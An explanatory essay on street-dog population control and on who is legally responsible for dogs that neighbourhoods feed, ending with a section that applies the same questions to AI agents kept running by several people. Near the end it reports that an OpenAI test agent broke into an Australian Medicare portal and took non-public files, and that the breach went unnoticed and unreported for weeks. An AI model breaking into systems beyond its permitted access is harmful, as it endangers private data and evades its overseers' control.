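A lost pet should be the easiest case for a shelter. If the brown bitch has a microchip or a tag, the staff can phone her family, and she needs a place for only a night or two. The butcher may also come looking for the yellow dog, but he would have to either take the dog home as his own or ask the shelter to put him back outside the shop. Nobody will come for the black dog, and few people will want to adopt an adult that is afraid of them. But a former street dog can make a good pet. A Turkish study of 75 adopted dogs found no significant difference in behaviour problems between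 those that had roamed without an owner and those that had been pets.

### How sterilisation reduces numbers

Sterilisation reduces births and leaves the sterilised dogs where they are. Killing a dog frees food and space for another, but a sterilised dog keeps using them until it dies. Numbers fall only as dogs die and fewer young ones replace them, so the effect is slow. Taylor and colleagues cite estimates that the full effect takes 13 to 18 years in India, up to 10 years in Brazil and more than 30 years for a shelter's programme in the United States.

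Sterilising females matters most because the number of litters depends on how many of them can breed. One male can mate with many females, so sterilising nine males in ten may hardly reduce the number of puppies, while sterilising the same share of females prevents most litters. Even so, 23 of the 29 papers on fertility control in the 2019 review concerned programmes that treated both sexes. Operating on males leaves fewer operations for females, though it may have other benefits, such as less fighting over mates.

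The share of females that a programme has to sterilise depends on how fast they could otherwise multiply. Let b be the average number of daughters per bitch each year that would survive to breeding age if nobody sterilised any dogs, and let d be the share of adult bitches that die each year. If a programme keeps a share c of bitches sterile, their number holds steady when

(1 − c) × b = d, or c = 1 − d/b

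If 30 per cent of bitches die each year and b is 0.6, the programme has to keep half of all bitches sterile to stop growth. If b is 0.9, the share rises to 67 per cent. It is higher still when fewer bitches die. With b still at 0.9 and a death rate of 20 per cent, it is 78 per cent. These figures leave out dogs that arrive from elsewhere.

Sterilisation programmes often aim to reach 70 per cent of dogs, as vaccination campaigns do, but the target has no comparable justification for sterilisation. Taylor and colleagues write that it has no theoretical or practical basis, and *Technology for Improving Street Dog Welfare and Capturing Data in Digital Format*, which discusses Indian programmes, reaches the same conclusion. *Long-term evaluation of a zoned catch-neuter-vaccinate-release program*, a study from Anuradhapura, Sri Lanka, explains that the right figure depends on survival, breeding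 frequency and litter size, which change with the food supply and disease outbreaks.

On New Providence in the Bahamas, researchers estimated that 83 per cent of females would have to be unable to breed for the population to level off. By the formula above, that means the island's bitches could produce nearly six surviving daughters for every bitch that died. If 70 per cent were sterilised, the population would still grow until lack of food or disease stopped it.

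Other sources of dogs limit how far sterilisation can reduce their numbers. In the imaginary town, keeping 65 per cent of street bitches sterile would eventually reduce the number of dogs from 1,000 to about 540, if the other flows stayed in proportion. Sterilising all of them would reduce it only to about 430, because owners would still abandon 100 dogs a year and another 50 would come from elsewhere. If the town sterilised 65 per cent and also stopped all abandonment, the number would fall to about 180. These are all best cases, because more puppies would probably survive as numbers fell.

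Sterilising pets can reduce both street births and abandonment, because roaming pets that cannot breed have no unwanted puppies for their owners to dump. In Anuradhapura, owners had sterilised 78 per cent of adult females within the city and 86 per cent outside it. Jai Dog, a programme in Thailand, takes a mobile clinic to each area once to sterilise pets, community-owned dogs and strays, then keeps a permanent clinic open nearby. *The impacts of dog sterilization campaigns in Thailand* reports fewer dogs per kilometre of road and a smaller share of puppies afterwards, with no rebound in later years, though the researchers do not claim to have shown that sterilisation caused these changes.

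### What a model can show

Yoak and colleagues' 2016 model of Jaipur, in north-western India, produced the figure most favourable to sterilisation. It simulated individual dogs and gave sterilisation and culling teams the same chance of catching them. Over 20 years, sterilisation reduced the population by about 75 per cent and culling by about 13 per cent. *Dynamic modeling of female neutering interventions for free-roaming dog population management* reports that the best results came from sending teams to the areas with the highest share of unsterilised females.

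Smith and colleagues also describe a North American model with a different outcome, in which culling did better over the first five years and the two methods did about equally well over 20 years. In models that included vaccination, culling was less effective against rabies than vaccination alone.

The Jaipur model, which relies on assumptions about births, deaths and movement, gives good reason to think that sterilising a caught dog can have a longer effect than killing it. It cannot show that sterilisation will reduce the number of dogs in a real city by three quarters, because that depends on whether teams can catch enough females every year and how many dogs wander in. A city would have to count its dogs for years to find out, and preferably count dogs elsewhere for comparison.

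### What happened in the field

The best-known successes are in India. In the old centre of Jaipur, teams kept about 65 per cent of females sterile, and the number of dogs fell by 28 per cent over eight years. In Jodhpur, Totton and colleagues counted dogs before and after two years of sterilisation. Numbers fell significantly in three of the five areas with results, where sterilisation coverage was 62, 66 and 67 per cent. A fall in the fourth area could have been due to chance. Numbers hardly changed in the fifth, which had the highest coverage, at 87 per cent.

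Sterilisation alone is unlikely to have determined the results, because the area with the highest coverage did not do best. The largest fall, 51 per cent in two years, is also hard to explain. Numbers would drop that much if 30 per cent of dogs died each year and none were replaced, yet roughly a third of the dogs in the area could still breed. Some dogs probably moved, died of something else or stayed out of sight during the later counts. The study had no control area to help separate these possibilities.

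In *Changes in free-roaming dog population demographics and health*, Smith, Kartal and colleagues (2025) evaluated a larger programme in Jamshedpur, eastern India, where teams sterilised and vaccinated 20,915 dogs between 2013 and 2016. They compared seven areas in the programme with three outside it. The table lists this study alongside the older ones and the Goa trial.

| Place | Sterilised | Period | Change with the programme | Change without it |
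|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaipur | 65% of females | 8 years | −28% | Not measured |
| Jodhpur, five areas | 62% to 87% | 2 years | −3% to −51% | Not measured |
| One site in Brazil | 88% | 14 months | +16% | +16% |
| Goa, five sites | 58% to 66% of females | About 2 years | −10% | −12% |
| Jamshedpur, seven sites | 61% at its peak | 4 years | +9% | +16% |

The studies in which dog numbers fell in what looks like a clear success had no comparison areas. In the studies that did have them, numbers changed in much the same way with or without the programme. The Brazilian study was small, with fewer than 100 dogs at each site. The Jamshedpur row compares the average counts from November 2014 and December 2018. Researchers did not choose the city's untreated areas at random, and its human population was growing by about 2 per cent a year, which may have meant more food for dogs.

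The Goa trial is the strongest evidence. Fielding and colleagues paired ten sites by location, size and human population, and chose one of each pair at random for sterilisation. Teams sterilised 3,222 dogs in campaigns that lasted about four months per site. Surveyors who did not know which sites had been chosen drove the same routes repeatedly, completing 3,617 surveys between May 2020 and January 2023.

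Breeding clearly fell. The number of puppies dropped by 40 per cent at the treated sites and 17 per cent at the others, and the share of females that were nursing fell by 26 per cent at the treated sites but barely changed elsewhere. But adult numbers fell at almost the same rate at both kinds of site. Given the margin of error, the fall at the treated sites could have been anywhere from 7 per cent larger to 11 per cent smaller than at the others, so a big effect on adult numbers within two years is unlikely.

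Fielding and colleagues suggest that preventing some births may have made little difference to the number of adults, because so few puppies normally live to adulthood, and that dogs also seem to have moved in. After the operations, the count of unsterilised males rose by 13 per cent at the treated sites and fell by 7 per cent at the others. Puppies could not account for the rise, since there were fewer of them. Sterilised dogs may defend their territory less, and residents of the treated sites reported less barking, but nobody tracked individual dogs to check where the new ones had come from.

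Two years may be too short. The surveys also began just after a strict pandemic lockdown had cut off much of the dogs' food, which makes the results harder to interpret. About 40 per cent of the dogs that people cared for at the untreated sites were already sterilised, which may have reduced the number of abandoned puppies there as well. The trial is good evidence against expecting one campaign to clear the streets of dogs quickly, but weaker evidence about a city-wide programme that continues for ten years.

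The size of the area probably matters a great deal, because dogs move in from outside. ICAM Coalition (2014) found in a draft review that researchers had rarely studied this immigration, but that it seemed very influential when they did. A circular site with a radius of one kilometre has two kilometres of boundary per square kilometre. A site with a radius of ten kilometres has a tenth as much, so dogs from outside make less difference to the total number of dogs.

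Sterilisation programmes also have to keep going. In Jamshedpur, the share of sterilised dogs in the treated areas fell from 61 per cent in late 2016 to 50 per cent two years later, after the recorded operations had ended. Many Indian programmes began without counting the dogs, according to *Technology for Improving Street Dog Welfare*. When residents saw little change, local authorities often withdrew funding.

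Cost makes sterilisation programmes harder to sustain. Taylor and colleagues list prices from about 6 dollars a dog in Bhutan to as much as 200 in Beijing. In Colombo, the Sri Lankan capital, the animal side of a programme that included sterilisation cost more than a million dollars over four years, up from about 190,000 in the previous four. The number of dogs rose slightly, perhaps because the city had stopped culling, but the share of nursing females fell from 8 to 1.1 per cent and bites fell by a third. If the only aim is to stop rabies, vaccination alone is usually better value.

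There are other reasons to sterilise street dogs. It reduces the number of puppies that are born and die within months. In Goa, surveyors found that unsterilised dogs were more likely than sterilised ones to be underweight, especially in the year after the lockdown. A town that sterilises dogs for these reasons should tell residents so, because those who expect fewer dogs will judge the programme by how many they see.

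### Who can agree to the operation

A team may need the owner's consent to sterilise a dog. Some owners refuse for religious reasons, and others because they believe surgery will spoil the dog's character. Surgery can also cause complications. In one Indian programme, about 3 per cent of dogs had a major complication in the first 24 hours. In a smaller group that vets watched for four days, 7 per cent did.

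A team catching dogs in the street often cannot tell whether a dog has anyone they could ask about it. In Jamshedpur, owners brought in only 1 per cent of the dogs that went through the clinic. Staff caught 62 per cent by hand and 36 per cent with nets. A dog that lets a stranger pick it up is probably used to people, so many of the roughly 13,000 dogs caught by hand may have had someone who fed them and would have liked a say in what happened to them.

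In Goa, 91 per cent of people in surveyed households said that free-roaming dogs should always or frequently be sterilised, but only 27 per cent of those at the treated sites knew that a campaign had taken place. People who support sterilisation in general can still object when a team takes the dog that sleeps on their step, especially if they find out only afterwards, from the notch in its ear.

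A vet who wants to sterilise the brown bitch can ask her family. Nobody has to consent for the black dog, so the council or charity that catches him decides. It is harder to know whose permission the vet needs for the yellow dog. The butcher might be happy to hold him for the injection, while the tea seller thinks castration is cruel and the phone-card seller has no opinion. None of them claims to own him, so it isn't obvious that any of them can give or refuse permission. If they all did claim him, one objection might be enough to stop the operation.

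A sterilisation team would be sensible to consult the people who feed a dog, even where no rule requires it. The feeders may know whether the dog has already been sterilised, and they are the only people likely to notice an infected wound after the team returns the dog.

Dogs that nobody can handle are the most likely to keep breeding. *Demographic characteristics of free-roaming dogs (FRD) in rural and urban India* found more sterilised dogs in the residential parts of Panchkula, a city in northern India, than in other parts, most likely because dogs there were easier to catch. A programme can therefore reach high sterilisation coverage on streets where dogs are easy to catch, while females that are harder to catch keep having puppies elsewhere. Surveyors also see shy dogs less often, which makes coverage look higher than it is.

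### Rubbish and regular feeders

Food control aims to reduce the number of dogs a place can support. In a model that Taylor and colleagues describe, changing that limit was the most effective way to alter the number of dogs. Locking bins and fencing off dumps is also cheap compared with sterilisation surgery. But Taylor and colleagues found no good evidence that removing rubbish had reduced dog numbers anywhere. One town reported success, although workers had also been collecting dogs from its streets.

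If the food supply is cut while owners go on abandoning pets and bitches go on having litters, the population can shrink only when more dogs starve. Hungry dogs may also fight over the remaining food or move to the next neighbourhood. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend cutting the food supply gradually, after checking that rubbish is what limits the number of dogs. The check is needed because dogs in some places get little nourishment from rubbish, and in others they eat rats.

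In the first year of the Goa surveys, when food was short after the lockdown, nursing females were 24 percentage points more likely to be underweight than other females. By the third year the gap had narrowed to 10 points. Suddenly clearing the dump would probably be hardest on nursing females, so it would make sense to sterilise them first.

Rubbish is only part of what street dogs eat. Smith, Kartal and colleagues cite a Bangalore study that found bakeries and houses were important food sources, along with garbage heaps. If the council fenced off the dump, the yellow dog would lose no food as long as the three traders kept feeding him.

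Getting feeders to stop is difficult when several people feed the same dog. If a butcher stops putting out scraps, the dog still gets rice from a tea seller and lunch from a woman who sells phone cards, and either may feed it more because it looks hungry. The butcher has given up something he enjoyed without reducing the number of dogs. All three would have to stop at about the same time, and none of them can make the others do it.

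Feeding also makes a dog easier to catch. If the traders stop feeding the yellow dog before a sterilisation team arrives, he may move to another market, where nobody knows him well enough to hold him.

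## Legal responsibility for dogs that a neighbourhood feeds

If a dog fed by three traders bites a schoolchild, her parents will want somebody to pay for the treatment. But feeding a dog rarely makes a person legally responsible for it. Under most legal systems, responsibility falls on an owner, a person who keeps or harbours the dog, or a public authority with a duty to deal with strays. A dog with several feeders may have no recognised owner or keeper, and the authority may owe the victim nothing.

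### How the law connects a dog to a person

The brown bitch causes few legal problems because her family owns her. They must have her vaccinated where the law requires it, anyone she injures can sue them, and they can ask for her back if the council takes her by mistake. Nobody has these duties or rights for the yellow dog until somebody admits to owning him, and the traders have good reason not to claim him after he has bitten a child.

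Many laws also cover people who keep a dog without owning it. England's Animals Act 1971 treats anyone who owns or possesses an animal as its keeper. Brazil's Civil Code makes an animal's owner or holder pay for the harm it does, unless the victim was at fault or the event was unavoidable. Ohio's dog-bite statute is broader and includes anyone who harbours a dog, which courts there have taken to mean a person who controls the premises where the dog lives and silently accepts its presence. An Ohio butcher who let a neighbourhood dog sleep in his yard might be liable. He would have a better defence if the dog slept on the pavement, and a tea seller who only put down rice for it would have an even better defence.

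A council may have a duty to vaccinate or collect strays without having to compensate everyone the dogs bite. Under Italy's Civil Code, an owner is liable for a bite unless a chance event caused it, but Italian courts generally expect someone bitten by an ownerless dog to prove that the responsible authority was negligent. A council that had vaccinated the dog and answered every complaint might therefore not have to compensate the schoolchild.

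Three useful questions about any shared dog are who must vaccinate him, who pays if he bites, and who may object when officials take him away. A country can settle one of these questions and leave the others open, roughly as India did in 2023.

### India's rules on community animals

India's central government issued the Animal Birth Control Rules in March 2023 under the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals Act 1960. According to Vikaspedia, a government information service, the rules require municipalities and panchayats (elected village councils) to vaccinate and sterilise street dogs.

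The ABC Rules, 2023 define a "community animal" as one born in a community for which no individual or organisation has claimed ownership, excluding wild animals. Pashudhan Praharee's *Rule 20 of ABC Rules, 2023*, a critical commentary on a livestock website, points out that this definition could include cats, rats and mice. Rule 7(2) describes street dogs, "community owned Indian dogs" and abandoned pedigree dogs all as homeless. "Community owned" here means that the dog lives among people but has no owner. If a resident who feeds such a dog claimed it, the dog would no longer be a community animal, and the resident would become an ordinary pet owner, responsible for the expense of keeping it.

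The Hindu quotes Rule 20 as requiring a residents' association, an apartment owners' association or the local body's representative to arrange feeding, including the places and times. The places must be away from children's play areas, entrances and staircases. Pashudhan Praharee's *Latest Rules & Regulations for Feeding Stray or Community Dogs* quotes a passage of the Rules in which a "designated feeder" has only one firm duty, not to leave litter, and may volunteer to help vaccinate, catch and release the dogs.

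Housing estates had been fighting over feeding strays for years. Hakim (2023), in *Can You Feed Stray Dogs In Housing Society?*, reports that the Bombay High Court closed a dispute between one estate's managers and its dog lovers because it thought the new Rules resolved the issue "optimally". The Hindu reports discontent in Chennai, where people who had struggled to get permission to keep a pet in their flats learned that their associations now had to arrange meals for strays.

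A team that catches a street dog does not need a feeder's consent. But Rule 11(19) requires the team to release the dog "at the same place or locality" after it recovers from surgery, and to record the date and time. This is worth more to feeders than a right to be consulted, because the dog must be returned whether or not anyone asked them. The Rules do not specify who should pay if the dog bites someone.

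### Where a dog may go back

India's Supreme Court opened a case about street dogs on its own initiative in July 2025, after a newspaper reported that a six-year-old girl had died of rabies. On 11 August, two judges ordered officials to create shelters immediately, move every street dog in the Delhi region into them, and never release the dogs. Harvard Law School puts the number of dogs at around one million. The judges also threatened "the strictest of actions" against anyone who interfered.

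Eleven days later, three other judges reversed most of this. JURIST's *India Supreme Court permits release of stray dogs after vaccination, sterilization* reports that they called the earlier order "too harsh" and said dogs would go back to their localities once vets had sterilised, vaccinated and dewormed them. Business Standard's *SC refuses to change verdict on stray dog removal from public institutions* adds that the judges excluded rabid and aggressive dogs from release and ordered councils to set up feeding zones.

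On 7 November 2025, the same three judges issued a nationwide order. Local authorities had to remove all stray dogs from schools, colleges, hospitals, sports complexes, and bus and railway stations, sterilise and vaccinate them, and put them in shelters. They could not release the dogs where they had caught them. Animal-welfare groups objected that this contradicted Rule 11(19).

Justice Sandeep Mehta (2026) rejected the objection in *In Re*, the court's judgment of 19 May. He reasoned that Rule 7(2) only sorts dogs into groups and gives them no right to stay anywhere. The Rules take their authority from the 1960 Act, so he read "same place or locality" in light of the Act's definition of a street, which covers roads, alleys and open spaces that the public can enter. A hospital or a college is not a street in that sense, so officials need not return a dog to one.

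The court's reasoning is weaker than its result. Rule 7(2) expressly includes dogs living "within a gated campus", words that Mehta had to read narrowly. Public access is also a poor test for a bus station, where people come and go all day. The court also upheld procedures from the Animal Welfare Board of India, a statutory body, that extend removal to children's parks, tourist sites and religious places, even though a public park is an open space that the public can enter. Fear of bites seems to explain why a dog cannot go back there more than the definition of a street does.

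Bar and Bench, a legal news site, says the judgment confirmed most of what the two judges had concluded the previous August. This is true for schools and hospitals but not for ordinary streets, where sterilise-and-return still applies. If the market were in India, a team that caught the yellow dog outside the butcher's would have to bring him back, but if they caught him ten minutes later in the bus station, he would go to a shelter, even though the same three people had fed him that morning. Mehta also told state governments to decide whether to extend removal to other crowded public places, which might include the market.

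Feeders who object can go to court, but they have little legal basis for a challenge once a dog is in one of these places. The judgment also protects officials from most criminal complaints over what they do in good faith to carry out the orders.

### Whether feeders are liable for bites

Indian newspapers have reported more than once that feeders must pay for dog bites. So far the court has ordered much less than that.

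At a hearing on 13 January 2026, Justice Vikram Nath said that for every bite, death or injury to a child or an elderly person, "we are likely going to fix heavy compensation by state". He then asked why people who feed dogs did not take the dogs home. A judge's remarks during argument do not bind anyone, although Republic World's *'For Every Dog Bite, Dog-Feeders Will Be Held Accountable'* (2026) treated these as a ruling.

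In the May judgment, Mehta asked whether people who feed or claim to care for street dogs would accept "tortious liability", a duty to compensate victims under the civil law of wrongs. He thought that anyone asserting a right to maintain dogs in public places should also make sure the dogs do no harm, but he left liability for dogs on the street as an open question.

Mehta required any animal-welfare group or student body that wants to feed or maintain stray dogs at an educational institution to give the institution's head a sworn statement accepting liability. Without that statement, the institution must not allow the feeding, and a head who allows it anyway faces "suitable action". The requirement came from a submission by NALSAR, a law university in Hyderabad whose Animal Law Centre looks after the campus dogs. Mehta allowed the centre to sterilise, vaccinate and release dogs there as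 an experiment, provided that it accepts liability for "any incident of stray dog bite occurring within the campus".

That wording is so broad that if a strange dog slips through the gate at night and bites a guard, the centre appears to be liable even though none of its members has ever seen the dog. The liability depends on where the bite happens, so feeding fewer dogs or vaccinating all of them would not remove it. A student society may also have no money, and the students who signed will have graduated within a few years.

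Mehta does not explain how the sworn statement fits with the order to remove every stray dog from educational institutions. NALSAR has explicit permission to release dogs on its campus. Another college might read the judgment as offering the same arrangement to any group that signs the statement, or as regulating feeders only until the dogs are removed. A cautious principal would probably choose the second reading, since banning feeding carries no legal risk for the college.

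The court used stricter language about officials, warning that municipal and state employees who keep ignoring its orders may face contempt proceedings, disciplinary action and liability in tort. But the judgment contains no scale of compensation and no scheme for claiming it. Some victims can already claim from the state, because in 2023 the Punjab and Haryana High Court held it primarily liable for injuries by stray animals and set minimum compensation of 10,000 rupees for each tooth mark.

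A later case about a bull may matter for dogs. In 2007, a stray bull in Sangrur, Punjab, attacked a man who later died of his head injuries. Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court asks states to stop cattle straying on roads* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court used his case to ask states to compensate victims. Deccan Chronicle's *Develop Mechanism for Compensation in Accidents due to Stray Animals* (2026) describes the direction more broadly, as covering stray animals, and adds that the court wants every animal tagged. A tag would help to find a bull's owner. It would also identify the yellow dog, but that dog has no owner to record.

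### The position in November 2026

The May judgment gave supervision to the High Courts, each of which had to open its own case and report to the Supreme Court every four months. The Supreme Court took up the first reports on 17 November. The New Indian Express' *'Lives lost due to stray cattle on roads'* reports that 19 states had reported on their compliance. The lawyer advising the court said that Assam and Bihar needed to improve and that Delhi's measures were still inadequate. The judges reserved their order on compliance, told people who wanted to join the case to go to their High Courts, and set a further hearing for January 2027 on an application about highways. They made no new ruling on feeders, so the May judgment still applies to them.

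Saxena (2026) reports in *SC Asks NHAI To Explore Setting Up Cattle Shelters Near Toll Plazas* that the judges also complained about dogs wearing collars roaming the grounds of the Gujarat and Delhi High Courts. Somebody had put the collars on, so court staff or lawyers may well be feeding these dogs, even though judges in the same buildings are supervising their removal.

Several High Courts have grown impatient with officials. In September, the Kerala High Court ordered monthly reports on local bodies' compliance (Jennath, 2026, *Kerala High Court Calls For Monthly Compliance Report From Local Bodies*). In October, a Delhi judge said the public was suffering because the authorities were apparently not careful to follow the Supreme Court's directions (Thapliyal, 2026, *Public Suffering Due To Authorities' Failure To Implement SC Directions*). In late November, the High Court for Punjab and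 Haryana told administrations to publish sterilisation figures every month on a dedicated website. Charities, volunteers and the state are also to try to set up adoption centres (Hindustan Times, 2026, *HC orders monthly sterilisation reports from Punjab, Haryana, Chandigarh*).

Amar Ujala's *राजस्थान* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report, says that Rajasthan's chief secretary and the highways authority were among those who did not reply to the High Court, even after a reminder of 28 October. Only the railways and district judicial officers had responded. One district, Churu, reported sterilising 3,884 dogs and vaccinating 7,127, but admitted that it did not yet have sterilisation centres in every area.

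Himachal Pradesh, a mountain state in northern India, has published more figures. Its 31 centres vaccinated 26,564 stray dogs in the first half of 2026 but sterilised only 3,709, about one for every seven vaccinated. In Kinnaur district, according to the newspaper Amar Ujala, vets vaccinated 559 dogs and sterilised none. The state's High Court criticised the government for neglecting the main aim, which the court took to be reducing the number of dogs. For controlling rabies alone, though, the state may have been right to put vaccination first.

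None of these figures gives the share of dogs that the teams reached. The form that the Supreme Court attached to its judgment has 28 items for each state to complete, including vets, centres, budgets, and dogs sterilised and vaccinated in the past six months. It has no item for bites, compensation, sworn statements from feeders or the number of stray dogs. Four-monthly reports in this format could show that a state is doing more, but not whether its streets are safer or who has paid the people bitten.

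Spending on sterilisation does not guarantee results either. Mehta cites a news report that a charity in Madhya Pradesh kept dogs' reproductive organs to bill the authorities repeatedly for the same operations. He advises councils to check charities' records before hiring them and to audit their work.

### Laws that name a carer

Some legislatures have passed laws on dogs that several people feed. In the Brazilian state of São Paulo, Law 12.916 of 2008 defines a *cão comunitário*, or community dog, as one that depends on the community where it lives and has ties to it, but has no single, defined person responsible for it. The authorities may pick the dog up to sterilise and register it. They return it to its community after a principal carer has signed an undertaking.

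Under a law like this, the butcher could sign for the yellow dog without becoming his owner. A vaccination team would know whom to call next year, and the traders would have a document to show if officials came for the dog. The law does not settle who pays if the dog bites someone. The Civil Code makes the owner or holder liable, so a court would have to decide whether a carer who has signed for a dog living on the pavement counts as its holder. Because of that risk, a careful lawyer might advise the butcher not to sign.

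Chile's 2017 law on responsible pet ownership, Law 21.020, defines a community dog as one that has no particular owner but that the community feeds and gives basic care. The definition does not assign these tasks to anyone in particular. Another part of the law makes an animal's owner or possessor responsible for it, and makes anyone who has an animal in their care liable as a guarantor for the harm it causes. A guarantor normally pays when the main debtor does not. With a community dog there may be no main debtor, so the carer could be liable for the full amount or could argue that there is no debt to guarantee.

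Italy's national law of 1991 stopped pounds from killing dogs unless they were seriously or incurably ill or had proved dangerous. Several regions, including Lazio and Campania, later recognised the *cane di quartiere*, or neighbourhood dog. The details vary, but typically public vets check that the dog is not dangerous, vaccinate, sterilise and microchip it, and let it stay where it was living, while the volunteers who already care for it continue to feed it and keep an eye on it. Anyone harmed by such a dog still has to show that an authority was at fault.

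### Turkey's move from return to collection

Turkey's animal-protection law of 2004 required municipalities to sterilise and vaccinate street dogs and put them back, much as India's Rules do. Parliament amended the law in July 2024, and municipalities must now collect the dogs and keep them in shelters until somebody adopts them. Vets may put down dogs that are dangerous or incurably ill. Municipalities have until the end of 2028 to build the shelters, and a mayor who fails to carry out these duties can go to prison for six months to two years. Turkey's Constitutional Court declined to annul the amendments in May 2025.

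When parliament passed the amendments, officials estimated that the country had about four million street dogs and shelter places for about 105,000, fewer than three places for every 100 dogs. Unless that changes, either most dogs will stay on the street whatever the law requires, or shelters will have to empty very quickly. The amendments do make responsibility clearer, since the municipality must deal with the yellow dog and the butcher can keep him only by adopting him.

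| System | Who must vaccinate | Who pays for a bite | What a feeder can rely on against removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, ordinary street | Local authority | The state in some places, unsettled elsewhere | The rule that sterilised dogs come back |
| India, campus | Local authority, or a group with permission | A group that has signed a sworn statement | Permission to run a programme there |
| São Paulo state | Public authorities | Owner or holder, perhaps including the carer | A signed undertaking |
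| Italian regions with neighbourhood dogs | Public vets | The authority, if negligent | Official recognition of the dog |
| Turkey since 2024 | Municipality | The municipality, if a court finds it at fault | Adoption |

None of these systems gives feeders a veto. Outside Turkey and the Indian campuses, feeders have little reason to want one, because the law usually lets a healthy, harmless dog return after treatment.

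### Would liability make feeders more careful or drive them away?

The first argument for making feeders pay for injuries is the harm to victims. The May judgment cites press reports of about 263,000 dog-bite cases and 17 deaths in Tamil Nadu in the first four months of 2026, compared with 625,000 and 34 in all of 2025. Karnataka reported more than 200,000 bites over the same four months and at least 25 deaths from rabies. People who encourage dogs to gather at a school gate create a risk for children who had no say in it. If feeders had to pay for injuries, they might choose a quieter place or stop feeding a dog that had begun to snap.

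These figures show that a great many people need treatment and perhaps compensation, but they are much weaker evidence against feeders. The total for the Bengaluru area includes bites by pets, and neither state's figures separate dogs that somebody feeds from dogs that live on rubbish. Holding feeders liable also wouldn't always produce the money for compensation. A tea seller may have less money than the family suing her, whereas a municipality can spread the cost across all its residents.

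One argument against holding feeders liable is that the dogs trust them, which could make them useful to a vaccination team. Staff in Jamshedpur caught dogs by hand, and households in Lusaka looked after unowned dogs, which suggests that people whom the dogs trust are not rare. If these people stopped feeding the dogs, teams would need nets more often and would hear later about a dog that had fallen ill. The passages on liability in the May judgment contain no evidence on whether fear of a lawsuit would make them stop.

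If feeders were liable for bites, at least some would probably stop feeding the dogs or hide that they do. Suppose the butcher thinks there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the yellow dog will bite somebody and he will have to pay 50,000 rupees. His expected cost is 1,000 rupees a year for an animal he does not own. He can avoid it by no longer putting out scraps, or by feeding the dog after dark and denying it. In both cases the dog stays in the market, and nobody will admit to knowing it when the vaccination team comes.

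Animal-welfare groups would rather hold the state responsible. At the January hearing, their lawyer argued that regulators would have prevented the crisis if they had done their job. Mehta partly agreed, blaming much of the present situation on "persistent failure" by state and local authorities. According to the Free Press Journal, activists were disappointed by the May judgment but cautiously welcomed its demand for more professional sterilisation programmes.

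The two aims conflict less if different parties meet them. A municipality could compensate anyone bitten by an unowned dog, while a registered feeder took on small duties, such as presenting the dog for vaccination, reporting a bite the same day and keeping to the agreed feeding place. The municipality could recover money from a feeder who ignored those duties. The butcher would then be safer coming forward than hiding, the reverse of his position on an Indian campus. São Paulo's undertaking and Rule 20's designated feeder each provide part of this arrangement.

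It could still fail, because councils that cannot answer a High Court's letters may not pay claims promptly, and few traders may want their names on an official list. NALSAR's experiment could be informative if the university records how many dogs its volunteers can handle, how many bites occur, and how many volunteers leave once the centre has accepted liability. Even then, a law school with its own Animal Law Centre would be an unusually favourable place to try it.

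## AI agents that are kept running by groups of users

Like a street dog, an AI agent needs regular supplies to keep going. Someone has to pay for its computing and give it access to the accounts and websites where it works. Different people may do these things, so the four questions about who feeds, confines, claims and handles a dog also apply to agents, with small changes.

### What keeps an agent running

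An AI agent relies on a model, a large file of numbers called weights, which a developer adjusts by training the model on data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI keep the weights of their main models private and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Each customer has an API key, a long code that identifies the account to bill, and the company can cancel the key. Other developers publish their weights and cannot recall the copies.

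A second program, called the harness, gives the model instructions and memory, connects it to tools and calls it again after each step. Hosting an agent means providing the computer that runs the harness. The agent also needs credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys to an email account, a social media profile or a cryptocurrency wallet.

Suppose four football fans run an agent that posts about their club. Ana pays for the API key, and Ben hosts the harness on a computer in his spare room. Carla opened the social media account and knows its password, and Dan wrote the instructions.

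| Question about a dog | Question about an agent | The football agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who feeds it? | Who pays for it and hosts it? | Ana pays, Ben hosts |
| Who confines it? | Who limits its permissions? | Carla and Dan |
| Who claims it? | Who claims it? | Nobody, once there is trouble |
| Who can handle it? | Who can stop it? | Ana or Ben, at least for a while |

Ana can stop the agent by cancelling her key, and Ben can stop it by unplugging the computer. Carla can only lock it out of one account. None of them can be sure of stopping it for good, because Dan has a copy of the instructions and could restart it on his laptop with his own key. Anyone who is the only supplier of a part can interrupt the agent by withdrawing it, but if several people could supply the same part, all of them have to stop. The three traders who feed the yellow dog would likewise all have to stop.

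The agent is semi-owned, like the yellow dog, because four people keep it running and none of them takes responsibility for it. If it libels a referee, each of them can say that somebody else was in charge.

In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) divide agents more finely, into six layers: weights, training, computing, harness, identity and ownership. They describe two ways control can fail. In an accountability gap, outsiders cannot find anyone responsible for the agent. In an incapacitation gap, they can find the responsible person, but that person cannot change or stop the agent. Their example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, non-AI software that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. The software kept running after a court sentenced one of its founders to more than five years in prison.

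### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

During an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

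| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal had a weakness | 88 |
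| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the delay before OpenAI's email as 84 days because it dates the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States.

The answer to all four questions is OpenAI, which paid for and hosted the agent, decided what it could do, acknowledged it and could have switched it off. OpenAI also chose to run the agent without the usual safeguards of its public models. The most similar dog is the brown bitch when she is out for the day, because she has a family but they do not know where she has been.

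OpenAI did not know about the breach for about the first two thirds of the 83 days. Its staff found it while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, by which time the agent had probably long since finished its task. Being able to switch an agent off is of little use to a company that is not watching it. OpenAI then knew for 29 days before it told the agency, by writing to a public inbox for security tips, where the message went unread for nearly a day and a half. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company's response.

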